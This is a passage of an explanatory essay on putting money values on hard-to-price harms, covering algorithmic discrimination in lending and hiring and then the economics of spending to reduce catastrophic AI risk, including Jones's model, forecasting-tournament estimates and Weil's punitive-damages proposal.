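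She is right about that, but an agency still reveals a minimum value when it spends money. By adopting the wider toilet rooms, the department showed that it thought each visit was worth at least 5 cents. If dignity is left unpriced, it could be used to justify anything. Eric Posner notes in *Dignity as a Value in Cost-Benefit Analysis by Rachel Bayefsky* that when a 2011 executive order told agencies they could consider dignity, many commentators worried, or hoped, that expensive rules would pass despite failing a cost-benefit test. A switching value guards against this because critics can ask whether the threshold is plausible. But it can't go into a total, so it is of limited use for adding discrimination to other harms.

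### What courts award

Judges cannot leave the figure blank. In Britain, employment tribunals award money for injury to feelings on top of any lost earnings. The Court of Appeal set three bands for these awards in 2002, in the case of a probationary police constable called Angela Vento, and senior judges now update them each year. For claims brought in the year from April 2025, the bands were:

| Band | Award |
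|---|---|
| Less serious cases | £1,200 to £12,100 |
| Middle band | £12,100 to £36,400 |
| Most serious cases | £36,400 to £60,700 |

County courts, which would hear a claim against a bank, use the same bands. If each of the 2,000 people in group B who went without a loan received the lowest award, £1,200, the total would be £2.4 million. At the bottom of the middle band, it would be £24.2 million. Correcting the model breaks even at £500, less than half the lowest award.

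Still, these awards are poor estimates of the average harm, because they go to people who discovered the discrimination, sued and won, and whose experiences were probably worse than most. The 2,000 may not know they were affected, because a lender's statistics can show how many people a fair model would have approved without identifying them.

In American employment discrimination cases, the maximum award for the same humiliation can depend on the employer's size and the type of discrimination. Since 1991, federal law has capped the combined damages for emotional harm and punishment at $50,000 for firms with 15 to 100 employees, rising in steps to $300,000 for firms with more than 500. Congress has never adjusted these caps for inflation, which has cut their real value by more than half. Victims of racial discrimination can often avoid the cap by suing under an older statute, but victims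 of sex discrimination generally cannot.

In January 2025, the EU's General Court set a useful precedent for small digital wrongs in *Bindl v Commission*. A German man had used a "Sign in with Facebook" link on a European Commission website, which sent his internet address to Meta in the United States without the safeguards that data-protection law requires. He had lost no money, but the court awarded him €400 for the uncertainty about what would happen to his data. This was a privacy case, but a biased algorithm can also do a small wrong to a very large number of people. A court deciding one claim doesn't have to consider how many others there could be, but a total on a common scale would include them. At €400 each, wrongs to 10 million people come to €4 billion.

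Economists have a more general reservation about using damages this way. Cohen and colleagues, whom the Department of Justice quotes, argue that a government deciding whether to fund a programme should ask what people would pay beforehand to reduce a risk, whereas a jury decides afterwards what would compensate a particular victim. Bayefsky adds that damages are also meant to deter other offenders, so their size is not purely a judgement about harm.

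### The welfare gap between Black and White Americans

A third approach measures the overall gap in welfare between two groups rather than the harm from individual acts. In *Race and Economic Well-Being in the United States* (2021), the economists Jean-Félix Brouillette, Charles Jones and Peter Klenow imagine someone who is about to live either as a randomly chosen White American or as a randomly chosen Black American. They ask to what fraction of its actual level White Americans' consumption would have to fall for her to be indifferent between the two. This measure, called consumption-equivalent welfare, accounts for life expectancy, consumption, leisure and inequality within each group.

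Leaving out leisure and inequality, the calculation looks like this:

L_B × (b + ln c_B) = L_W × (b + ln(λ × c_W))

L is life expectancy, c is yearly consumption, and the subscripts stand for Black and White. The constant b sets how much a year of life is worth compared with consumption, and λ is the fraction to find. For example, if Black Americans live 75 years and White Americans 79, Black consumption is 70% of White consumption, and b is 5 with White consumption as the unit, then λ is 0.55. The consumption gap alone would give 0.70, and the four-year gap in life expectancy lowers it further.

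Brouillette and colleagues estimate that Black Americans' welfare was less than 30% of White Americans' in 1940, roughly 40% in 1984 and about 60% in 2019. Comparing only incomes would have missed much of this gap, because it leaves out the years of life lost to earlier death.

The unit suits a common scale well. Jones has used similar welfare functions to calculate how much society should pay to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Both calculations depend on the value of a year of life, which economists usually infer from the value of a statistical life. If b were 3 in the illustration, λ would be 0.61 instead of 0.55.

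As a price for discrimination, though, the figure is too broad, because it includes every cause of the gap, from present-day bias to wealth that families lost generations ago, and doesn't show how much of the gap is due to a lender's model. It is also too narrow, because it leaves out the insult of discrimination. If two groups had the same consumption, leisure and life expectancy, the measured gap would be zero, even in a country that forced them to use separate entrances.

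### What people say they would pay

The obvious way to price the insult of discrimination is to survey people. In a typical choice experiment, researchers show people pairs of lenders that differ in fairness, fees and other features, and ask which they would choose. If passing a bias audit makes people 6 percentage points more likely to choose a lender, and each extra £10 in fees makes them 2 points less likely, the audit is worth about £30 to them.

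Published estimates of this kind for biased algorithms are hard to find. The closest recent experiment is in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026), in which 1,919 American job seekers each made eight choices between pairs of AI hiring systems. An independent bias audit raised the chance that people would choose a system by 6.8 percentage points. The option to have a human review a rejection raised it by 15.6 points, and cutting the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected from 30% to 10% raised it by 28.5 points.

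None of the options involved wages or fees, so these results can't be converted into money. Wang and colleagues warn that the effects are not rates of exchange, so the results also don't show that an audit is worth a cut of about 5 points in wrongful rejections. Each effect is an average over people who may care a great deal, a little or not at all. The job seekers also learned only that an audit was available, not what it had found, so the amount they would pay for an audit would not measure what they would pay to be free of bias.

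In the same experiment, people didn't value audits, human reviews or the right to opt out of automated assessment noticeably more as the error rate rose. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that applicants value fair procedure partly for its own sake. They note that their design cannot rule out other explanations, but if they are right, an analyst who prices only the wrongful rejections will miss part of what applicants want.

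The answers probably also depend on whom researchers ask and when. In the online experiment reported in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), participants' ratings of an algorithm's fairness depended heavily on whether it had decided in their favour, more so than on whether it was described as strongly biased against particular groups. Most of the bank's applicants get their loans, so a survey of all applicants might put a low price on a harm that falls on those who are refused.

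### Counting the wish to discriminate

Economists have had more success in measuring how much money people will give up to discriminate than in pricing the harm to victims. In *The Price of Prejudice*, Hedegaard and Tyran (2018) gave young people in Denmark a temporary job and let them choose a co-worker. A co-worker from another ethnic group could be more productive and so raise their earnings. Those who discriminated gave up 8% of their earnings on average to avoid working with someone from the other group.

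Some people would pay to keep members of an ethnic minority out of their building, and a standard cost-benefit analysis adds this to everyone else's willingness to pay. Suppose an online letting agency's algorithm could steer ethnic-minority applicants away from certain buildings. The 1,000 existing tenants would each pay £40 a year for this, or £40,000 in total. The 100 affected applicants would each pay £300 a year for equal treatment, which comes to only £30,000, so by this method the agency should discriminate.

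In the 1980s, two American law professors debated this problem in the case of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination. In Gary Becker's standard economic model, a prejudiced employer behaves as if hiring a Black worker carried an extra cost on top of the wage. If that distaste counts as a cost, a ban appears to reduce total welfare by forcing employers into deals they dislike. John Donohue (1986) replied in *Is Title VII Efficient?* that this ignores competition. Unprejudiced employers hire good workers whom others turn away, earn higher profits and gradually drive the rest out of business. A ban speeds this up, and the gains from the faster change could exceed the costs, even counting prejudiced employers' distaste. In *The Efficiency and the Efficacy of Title VII*, Richard Posner (1987) objected that speeding up the process and administering the law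 also have costs, and he doubted that the law had helped Black workers much.

Whichever side was right about the economics, the argument is troubling because it makes the case for banning discrimination depend on how fast markets adjust and how much litigation costs. If prejudice were stronger or competition weaker, the same reasoning could favour repeal.

Several philosophers and economists have therefore proposed leaving some preferences out. John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, would have excluded those based on malice, envy or sadism. But that might not exclude the preference of a tenant who wants neighbours like himself and wishes nobody harm. Ronald Dworkin instead separated what people want for themselves from what they want others to have. Excluding all preferences about other people would remove the tenants' £40,000, but it would also remove generous preferences.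 For example, the Department of Justice listed among the benefits of its access rules the value that people, disabled or not, place on living in a country that protects disabled people.

Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein (2017), in *Moral commitments in cost-benefit analysis*, offer a rule that agencies could apply. Regulators should count people's moral concerns, measured by willingness to pay, unless the law excludes them. This would count the concern for disabled people but exclude the tenants' prejudice, since equality law forbids landlords to act on it. The Department of Justice had already reasoned similarly about prisons. It considered whether the public might pay less to protect prisoners than to protect other people, but refused to lower its figures for that reason because Congress had passed the law partly to counter this indifference.

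This seems the most workable of the three, but it relies on existing law to decide which preferences count. An analyst using it in 1960 would have had to count satisfying many employers' prejudices as a benefit, and it gives little help to an analyst asking today whether to extend equality law to a new kind of algorithm. The rule also cannot easily remove prejudice that is already in market prices. If buyers avoid a neighbourhood because of who lives there, house prices fall, and an analyst who values a policy by its effect on those prices includes the prejudice without noticing.

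### Income and distributional weights

The applicants lost to the tenants partly because there were fewer applicants. They may also have offered less because they had less money. If people would give up the same share of their income to escape the same harm, a person with three times the income would offer three times as much, and the harm to her would count three times as heavily in money terms.

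Bar-Gill (2021), in *Willingness to Pay*, shows how much willingness to pay can favor richer people. An American at the 70th percentile of wealth has 14.7 times as much as one at the 30th. If welfare grows with the logarithm of wealth, a policy that helps the richer person can rank higher on willingness to pay than one that would raise the poorer person's welfare by nearly 14.7 times as much.

The best-known dispute over this was about the value of lives. The 1995 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which advises governments on climate science, estimated the cost of deaths from warming. *Taking "All Men Are Created Equal" Seriously* (Courard-Hauri and Lauer, 2012) recounts that the report valued a death at $1.5 million in a rich country, $300,000 in a middle-income one and $100,000 in a poor one. Governments of poorer countries protested for months, and the panel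 changed the summary for policymakers. The economists responsible said, correctly, that they had only reported what people in each country would pay to reduce their risk of dying. But when an analyst adds such figures together to choose a policy, preventing one death in a rich country counts as much as preventing fifteen in a poor one.

Cost-benefit analysts correct for this with distributional weights, which are welfare weights applied to money. Courard-Hauri and Lauer derive them by assuming that everyone's life has equal value. On that assumption, if the dollar value of a life is 15 times higher in a rich country than in a poor one, a dollar must matter 15 times as much to people in the poor country. On the IPCC's figures, the weights would be 1, 5 and 15. Analysts then have to apply them to everything, not just to deaths. If they only raised the value of life in poor countries to the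 rich-country level, they would recommend spending money on cleaner air when people there would rather spend it on escaping poverty.

The next table applies weights to two applicants whom the bank refuses because of their ethnicity. Each would give up 1% of her income to avoid this. The weights follow the UK government's formula, with a national median income of £36,000 and two different exponents.

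| Income | Willingness to pay | Weighted, exponent 1 | Weighted, exponent 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £24,000 | £240 | £360 | £407 |
| £72,000 | £720 | £360 | £292 |

Without weights, the harm to the richer applicant counts three times as much as the harm to the poorer one. An exponent of 1 makes the two harms count equally, and the official British exponent of 1.3 makes the harm to the poorer applicant count more.

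The exponent is hard to choose because, as Hammitt (2026) finds in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, each of the usual methods depends on a strong assumption. Some researchers infer the exponent from people's attitudes to risk. Someone who values an even chance of £20,000 or £40,000 at £28,284 is behaving as if welfare were the logarithm of income, which gives an exponent of 1. But she may just dislike gambling, and we can't tell from her choice how much less an extra pound would matter to her at £40,000 than at £20,000. Other researchers use happiness surveys, which requires assuming that one person's 7 out of 10 means the same as another's, or tax rates, which reflect what legislators wanted. Hammitt concludes that people have to choose the weights by judgement. Some philosophers disagree with him about risk and argue that choices between gambles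 do reveal how much better off one outcome makes a person than another.

Official guidance on weighting differs accordingly. British officials use an exponent of 1.3. The version of the White House manual that the US budget office withdrew in 2025 accepted weights and suggested an exponent of 1.4, but Hammitt notes that the restored 2003 text does not endorse weighting. American officials can still describe who gains and who loses, but their main total counts a dollar equally for everyone.

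This matters less for deaths within one country, because both governments normally use a single average value of a statistical life for the whole population, which has much the same effect as giving poorer people a higher weight. No such average exists for discrimination. An analyst who valued pandemic deaths at the official average, but biased lending at what its victims would pay to avoid it, would give poorer people's harms a lower value only when the harm was bias. Bar-Gill favours a uniform average where people other than the beneficiaries pay for a policy. The choice is less clear if the bank recovers the cost of a fairer model from applicants, because a high average could make poorer applicants pay more for fairness than it is worth to them.

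Weights don't solve the problem of prejudice, however. If the 100 rental applicants earn £24,000 each and the tenants earn the median, an exponent of 1.3 raises the applicants' total from £30,000 to about £51,000, which is more than the tenants' £40,000. But with 1,500 prejudiced tenants instead of 1,000, the tenants' total rises to £60,000, and the calculation favours discrimination again.

### Willingness to accept and who holds the right

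The result changes if the letting agency has to buy the applicants' consent. Each applicant might pay £300 for equal treatment but demand £900 to give it up. At £900 each, their total is £90,000, which is more than the total for even 1,500 tenants.

Ordinary income effects explain little of a gap like this. If welfare is the logarithm of income, someone on £24,000 who would pay £300 to avoid a harm should accept £304 to put up with it. But *A New Meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA Disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014) found that willingness to accept was on average a little over three times willingness to pay. One possible reason is that people feel losses more keenly than gains. The economist Michael Hanemann also showed in 1991 that the gap can be very large when money is a poor substitute for the thing at stake, as it plausibly is for equal treatment.

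An analyst can't choose between the two measures without first deciding who holds the right. Asking the applicants what they would pay for equal treatment presumes that the agency may discriminate unless somebody pays it to stop. Asking what they would accept presumes that it may not discriminate unless they agree. With 1,000 tenants, each presumption supports itself:

- If the tenants are entitled to a segregated building, the applicants offer £30,000 to change this. The tenants would demand at least £40,000, so segregation stays.
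- If the applicants are entitled to equal treatment, the tenants offer £40,000 to change this. The applicants would demand £90,000, so equal treatment stays.

Cost-benefit analysis cannot determine which of these starting points is right. Bar-Gill suggests that willingness to accept may be the better measure when a policy removes an existing entitlement. Equality laws give applicants such an entitlement, and courts generally do not accept customers' prejudice as an excuse for violating it. The Department of Justice's $480,000 figure is conceptually closer to willingness to accept than its $310,000 figure, although it is based largely on what juries thought fair rather than on what victims said they would accept.

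Willingness to accept is difficult to add up across people. Some people would refuse any sum to let a bank discriminate against them, and a single such answer makes the total infinite. Survey researchers often treat these answers as protests and drop them, which excludes the people who feel most strongly. If an analyst keeps them, each applicant effectively has a veto.

The choice between willingness to pay and willingness to accept also has to be consistent across harms. Official values for deaths are normally based on willingness to pay, but people could equally claim a right not to have an AI company expose them to a risk of catastrophe, which would support using willingness to accept. If an analyst values discrimination by what its victims would accept and a pandemic by what the public would pay to prevent it, the mismatch may triple the apparent importance of biased lending relative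 to the pandemic.

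## Putting a price on catastrophic AI risk

Analysts who price catastrophic risk normally multiply the expected deaths by the value of a statistical life. The approach goes back at least to Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) and Jason Matheny's article *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007). Both used it to argue that willingness to pay to avoid existential risks is high. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

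Unlike discrimination, death has an official monetary value. It is harder to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and how much a given sum of money would reduce that probability.

### A $400 billion package against three catastrophes

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the package to cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years. They count only the benefits to Americans. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

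| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the decade's risk of catastrophe | a judgment | 0.1 percentage points |
| Chance that an American dies if one happens | 5 billion ÷ 9 billion | 5/9 |
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 0.1 × 5/9 | 0.055 percentage points |
| Expected American lives saved | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million each | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
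| Value after discounting | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 | $646 billion |

On these figures the package is worth about 1.6 times its cost. Most of the inputs are cautious. The US Department of Transportation's 2021 range for the value of a statistical life started at about $7 million, with a main figure of $11.8 million, and 7% is the higher of two discount rates in federal guidance. Shulman and Thornley also assume that the government pays everything at the start and that the benefit arrives only at the end of the decade. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Those years are worth $517 billion, so the package is worth more than it costs even if future generations are given no weight.

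The 0.1 points in the first row is a judgment, and every later row rises or falls in proportion to it. To make it plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds that differ in everything we are unsure about. They claim the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This helps readers picture the number but adds no evidence for it. Their best estimate is 0.5 points. With that estimate, a 3% discount rate and the department's main value of life, the benefits come to $8.05 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. A sceptic can use their cautious figures to find the switching value, the cut in risk at which the package breaks even. It is about 0.062 points, or a catastrophe prevented in 1 of every 1,600 worlds.

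The overall probability of catastrophe appears nowhere in the table. It matters only because a cut of 0.1 points is easier to believe if the risk is large to begin with. Shulman and Thornley take their estimates for the next hundred years from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Assuming that the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

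1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 17%

If the risk is the same in every decade, it is 1.85% per decade, and the package has to remove about a twentieth of that.

The $646 billion figure pools three dangers, so it is not the price of AI risk alone. AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's estimates but very little of the budget. Of the roughly $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise, about $300 billion would go on biological measures such as vaccines and wastewater monitoring, and at most $10 billion on AI safety and governance. That $10 billion would break even if it cut the risk by 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1 in 65,000. This is a small reduction, but nobody has shown that research funding would achieve it.

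For pandemics, Shulman and Thornley have a second argument that doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 happen about once a century, and one estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly risk of another by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth $32 billion a year, more than the biological measures would cost. The same argument can't be made for AI because there is no comparable record of past AI catastrophes.

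### Jones's model of how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) starts with a simple estimate. If a life is worth $10 million, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is more than a year's GDP (national output) per person, about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, it comes to a little over 5% of GDP a year. This is a ceiling because it is the price of removing the whole risk, which no one knows how to do.

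Jones then builds a model that allows for imperfect spending. A representative person has income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk of extinction and consumes the rest, c. The risk, δ(x), falls as x rises. If she survives, the rest of her life is worth V. She chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × V

At the best level of spending, the welfare she loses by giving up one more dollar equals the welfare she gains from the lower risk:

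u′(c) = −δ′(x) × V

Here u′(c) is the welfare from one more dollar of consumption and −δ′(x) is the cut in risk from one more dollar of spending. Jones measures effectiveness, η, as the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1%, which is −δ′(x) × x ÷ δ(x). Putting this into the equation and rearranging gives

x ÷ c = η × δ(x) × V ÷ (u′(c) × c)

If s is the share of income she spends on safety, x ÷ c is the same as s ÷ (1 − s), so

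s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

The last term is the value of her remaining life in years of consumption. At $10 million and yearly consumption of $56,000, it is about 180. For the other two, Jones uses numbers he considers low: a risk of 1%, and a fall of 0.01% in that risk for each 1% increase in spending. The rough answer is

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The full model replaces the guess about effectiveness with a curve relating spending to risk. In the baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75%. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. This falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5% or a life is worth $5 million, and to 5.9% if spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk. Jones also ran 10 million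 simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, such as 0% to 2% for the risk. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the simulations, but it was zero in 33% of them.

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In the model this happens when

ξ × T × WTP < 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years and WTP is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, as a fraction of a year's GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were five times less effective, the result would be 0.6, and if the initial risk were 0.1% it would be 0.3, so in both cases the best amount is zero.

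The published version, a chapter in a 2025 book from the National Bureau of Economic Research, has the same headline figures. But Jones refers there to risks over the next "decade or two", while the working paper referred to the next decade. If the period is twenty years instead of ten, the baseline drops from 15.8% of GDP a year to 10.2%.

These results are hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of life. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP costs about $85,000 per person and lowers each person's risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million a life. Spending 15.8% a year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk by a third of a point, worth about $33,000. The likely cause is a mismatch of units. The model treats the ten years as one period, so income means ten years' income, but the value of life is still measured in single years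 of consumption. Converting the value of life from 180 years of consumption to 18 ten-year periods cuts the result of the test above from 3 to 0.3 and the best amount to spend in the baseline to zero. The rough answer needs the same correction. If the spending lasts ten years, the total is 1.8% of one year's consumption, or 0.18% a year.

In Jones's baseline, spending reduces the risk far less than Shulman and Thornley expect, so the result doesn't show that spending on AI safety is a waste. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. In the baseline, the first $400 billion would cut it by less than 0.005 points, about a twentieth as much. The case for spending is strong under Shulman and Thornley's assumption but fails under the baseline's, and there is little evidence for either. In slides from August 2025, Jones suggests that $100 billion, a third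 of 1% of GDP, is easy to justify. Counting only American lives, at $10 million each, that sum breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.003 points.

### How far the answer moves with the probability

Jones's 1% is lower than most AI researchers' estimates. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them, in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Such surveys are a weak basis for a price. Shulman and Thornley note that small differences in wording implausibly changed the answers to an earlier survey.

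A 2022 forecasting tournament shows how much the choice of expert matters. Over four months, more than 200 people estimated the chances of various disasters. Some were specialists and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Effective Altruism Forum post *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* converts their estimates into monetary values using Shulman and Thornley's method.

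The superforecasters gave a 0.73% chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050. Assuming a 10% death rate among the roughly 375 million Americans alive by then, that is about 274,000 expected American deaths. Removing 1% of the risk would save about 2,740 lives, worth $19 billion at $7 million per life, or $8.4 billion after 28 years of discounting at 3%. The post gives money values only for the superforecasters. The expert values below come from applying the same steps to the experts' probabilities.

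| By 2050 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI kills over 10% of humanity | 0.73% | 5% |
| Value of removing 1% of that risk | $8.4 billion | about $57 billion |
| Chance that AI causes extinction | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Value of removing 1% of that risk | $3.4 billion | about $125 billion |

For extinction, the experts' figure is about 37 times the superforecasters'. The table also shows how rough the method is. In the experts' column, preventing extinction is worth more than preventing all catastrophes that kill over 10% of humanity, even though those catastrophes include extinction. This happens because the post counts only the minimum 10% of deaths for every catastrophe.

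If the tournament's superforecasters are right, Shulman and Thornley's cut of 0.1 percentage points also can't be applied to AI alone. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, and no policy can take 0.1 percentage points off that. The experts put it at 0.35%, which is high enough for such a cut. These forecasts are four years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since, so either group might give different numbers now.

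Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach much larger sums in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They ask what share of consumption people would give up, every year and for ever, to remove a risk of extinction from AI that would otherwise make them very rich. If consumption would grow by 30% a year, the discount rate is 3% and welfare is the logarithm of consumption, people would give up 87.5% to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Their figures follow the formula

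share given up = 1 − e^(−20.8 × p)

where p is the probability. At 1% the share is 19%, and at 0.1% it is 2%, so for small risks the share is about twenty times the probability.

About half of the 20.8 comes from the assumed growth. The rest comes from how far today's consumption is above the level at which life would have no value. The published figures imply that this level is about 1/47,000 of today's consumption, or a dollar a year for someone living on $47,000. That seems much too low, though raising it to a hundredth of today's consumption only reduces the 87.5% to 77%.

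The answer depends even more on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Growiec and Prettner measure this with an exponent like the 1.3 in the UK government's welfare weights. They calculate the highest risk of immediate extinction that a planner should accept in return for growth of 30% a year instead of 1.75%. With an exponent of 1, the highest acceptable risk is 45%. With 1.5, which they consider realistic, it is 0.28%, and with 2 it is about 0.001%. When the exponent is above 1, welfare has an upper limit, so even unlimited wealth can't make up for more than a small chance of extinction. Growiec and Prettner warn that the exponent comes from studies of how individuals handle ordinary financial risks, and may not describe how a society should treat its own extinction.

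### Why a value taken from small risks may not fit large ones

Economists usually estimate the value of a statistical life from what people pay, or what extra wages they demand, when their yearly risk of death changes by about 1 in 10,000. Multiplying that value by a much larger risk assumes that willingness to pay rises in proportion to the risk, which can't continue for long because people have limited money.

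The next table shows this for someone who consumes $56,000 a year. The last column assumes that her welfare is the logarithm of her consumption and that she has to pay within one year.

| Risk removed | At a fixed $10 million per life | What she would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $991 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | about $46,600 |
| 1 in 10 | $1,000,000 | just under $56,000 |

For the smallest risk, the two columns are almost equal. For a 1 in 10 risk, she would give up nearly everything, and the straight-line figure is still about 18 times too high. If she could spread the payments over forty years, she would pay about $98,000 for the second risk and $807,000 for the third, much closer to the straight-line figures. One person can do this by borrowing, but humanity as a whole has nobody to borrow from.

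This objection hardly affects Shulman and Thornley, whose package cuts each American's risk by 0.055 percentage points over a decade, or about half of 1 in 10,000 per year. It does apply to Jones's opening estimate of $100,000 for a 1% risk, and is one reason he needs a model in which each extra dollar of lost consumption reduces welfare more than the last.

A second difficulty is that everybody would die together. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, Chevalier (2025) points out that Jones has to treat the loss of all human life as the sum of the individual losses. Someone who pays for a safer car expects her children and her country to outlive her. She might pay far more to avoid a disaster that would kill them too. Growiec and Prettner give an evolutionary reason to expect this: a population can replace individuals who die separately, but not if everyone dies at once.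 But Chevalier also notes that the public may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of individual deaths, and that some philosophers doubt it is bad at all.

She tests the official values against what governments have spent on deflecting asteroids. By her rough calculation, the United States spent less than $2 billion on this from 2015 to 2024 and about $300 million in 2025. She allows a generous total of $3 billion, and guesses that it cut the chance of a strike that would devastate the country by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. For 340 million people, that is

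$3 billion ÷ (0.000012 × 340 million) = about $0.75 million per life

This is a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a person who will be ten years older when the risk arrives. Spending may be low even if people place a high value on survival. Chevalier suggests that the public may find very small probabilities hard to judge, and that each country may hope another will pay, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. Both problems seem worse for AI, because the probability is a matter of opinion and a country that slows AI development may lose business to one that doesn't.

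The third difficulty is that AI catastrophe has no track record from which to estimate its odds, whereas people who accept dangerous jobs for higher pay have some idea of the odds because others have done those jobs before. Danial Lashkari, who also commented on Jones's work, asks in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* whether society should be averse to ambiguity, meaning risks whose probability it doesn't know. An ambiguity-averse planner would take a range of plausible probabilities and choose the policy that does best if the worst of them is true. With the tournament's range for extinction by 2050, that planner would use the experts' 1.1% rather than the superforecasters' 0.03%. Lashkari also mentions possible AI catastrophes that kill nobody, such as a permanent concentration of power, for which the value of a statistical life is no help.

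Some corrections would raise the price of a catastrophic death. British and American officials have recommended higher values for deaths from cancer than for accidents, because dying of cancer is usually more unpleasant. Shulman and Thornley suggest that the same applies to death in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic. The standard value seems defensible for a policy that changes each person's risk slightly, if the analyst states that it leaves out any extra loss from everyone dying together. For risks of several per cent per person, it is not a reliable measure of what people would pay.

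### Charging AI companies through the courts

A government that accepted one of these prices would still have to decide who pays it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to charge AI companies for the risks they create. Ordinary damages can't do this for the worst harms. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue the company, and a company that killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had paid the full damages. In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2024), Weil said that insurance policies tend to cover no more than around $10 billion, enough for about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. Beyond that point, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster might be.

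Weil proposes punitive damages, which courts add to a victim's compensation to punish or deter. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been much worse, the company would also pay for the disaster it risked. Suppose a system does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 people, and deploying it also created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Dividing this among the 100 victims would give each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000 in compensation.

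Some injuries are better warnings of catastrophe than others, so the full formula, which Weil sets out in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, includes an adjustment:

punitive award = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate. C_P is the plaintiff's own compensation, and C_T is the total for everyone the company can compensate. E_P measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and E_A is the average of E_P across all the injuries. If E_P is half of E_A, the plaintiff in the example gets $10 million instead of $20 million. An applicant who sued a bank over its biased lending model would probably get nothing extra, because correcting the model does little to prevent a catastrophe.

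The price depends heavily on the smallest probabilities. In the interview, Weil imagines a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction. At $10 million per expected death, the company would owe $1 billion for the first risk (100 expected deaths) and $80 billion for the second (about 8,000). A jury would therefore base nearly all of the award on the probability for which it had the least evidence, and the total would be eight times what Weil thinks insurers will cover. The value per life is also uncertain, because American courts usually award less for a death than regulators would. This is partly because damages leave out what the victim's life was worth to the victim.

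Weil would have expert witnesses estimate N from tests of what an AI system can do and how it tends to behave. He accepts that juries would make mistakes, but argues that the incentive works as long as they don't consistently err in one direction. That is a fair point about random errors, since a company deciding whether to release a system cares about the average award it expects. But consistent error seems the greater danger, because jurors would always be hearing about a system that had just hurt someone. Weil says jurors should consider only what the company knew, or should have known, when it trained or released the system.

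Existing American law would not allow most of this. As Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and no court has based them on a disaster that didn't happen. The Constitution also limits the ratio of punitive damages to compensation, and in the example above with 100 victims, that ratio is 200 to 1. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change. He would also require companies to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for systems with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't get a system insured couldn't release it.

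Other critics agree with his account of the problem but doubt his solution. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulators act. Weil disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), arguing that liability tackles the core problem directly. He also told AXRP that liability makes companies responsible for finding safety measures that regulators don't yet know how to specify. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises the more basic problem that smaller harms linked to the catastrophic risk may be hard to find. Weil concedes that his scheme would work poorly if disasters come without near misses, and that companies might learn to prevent the near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, he also accepts that a company can't reasonably be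 held liable for the harm it does by pushing its rivals to move faster.

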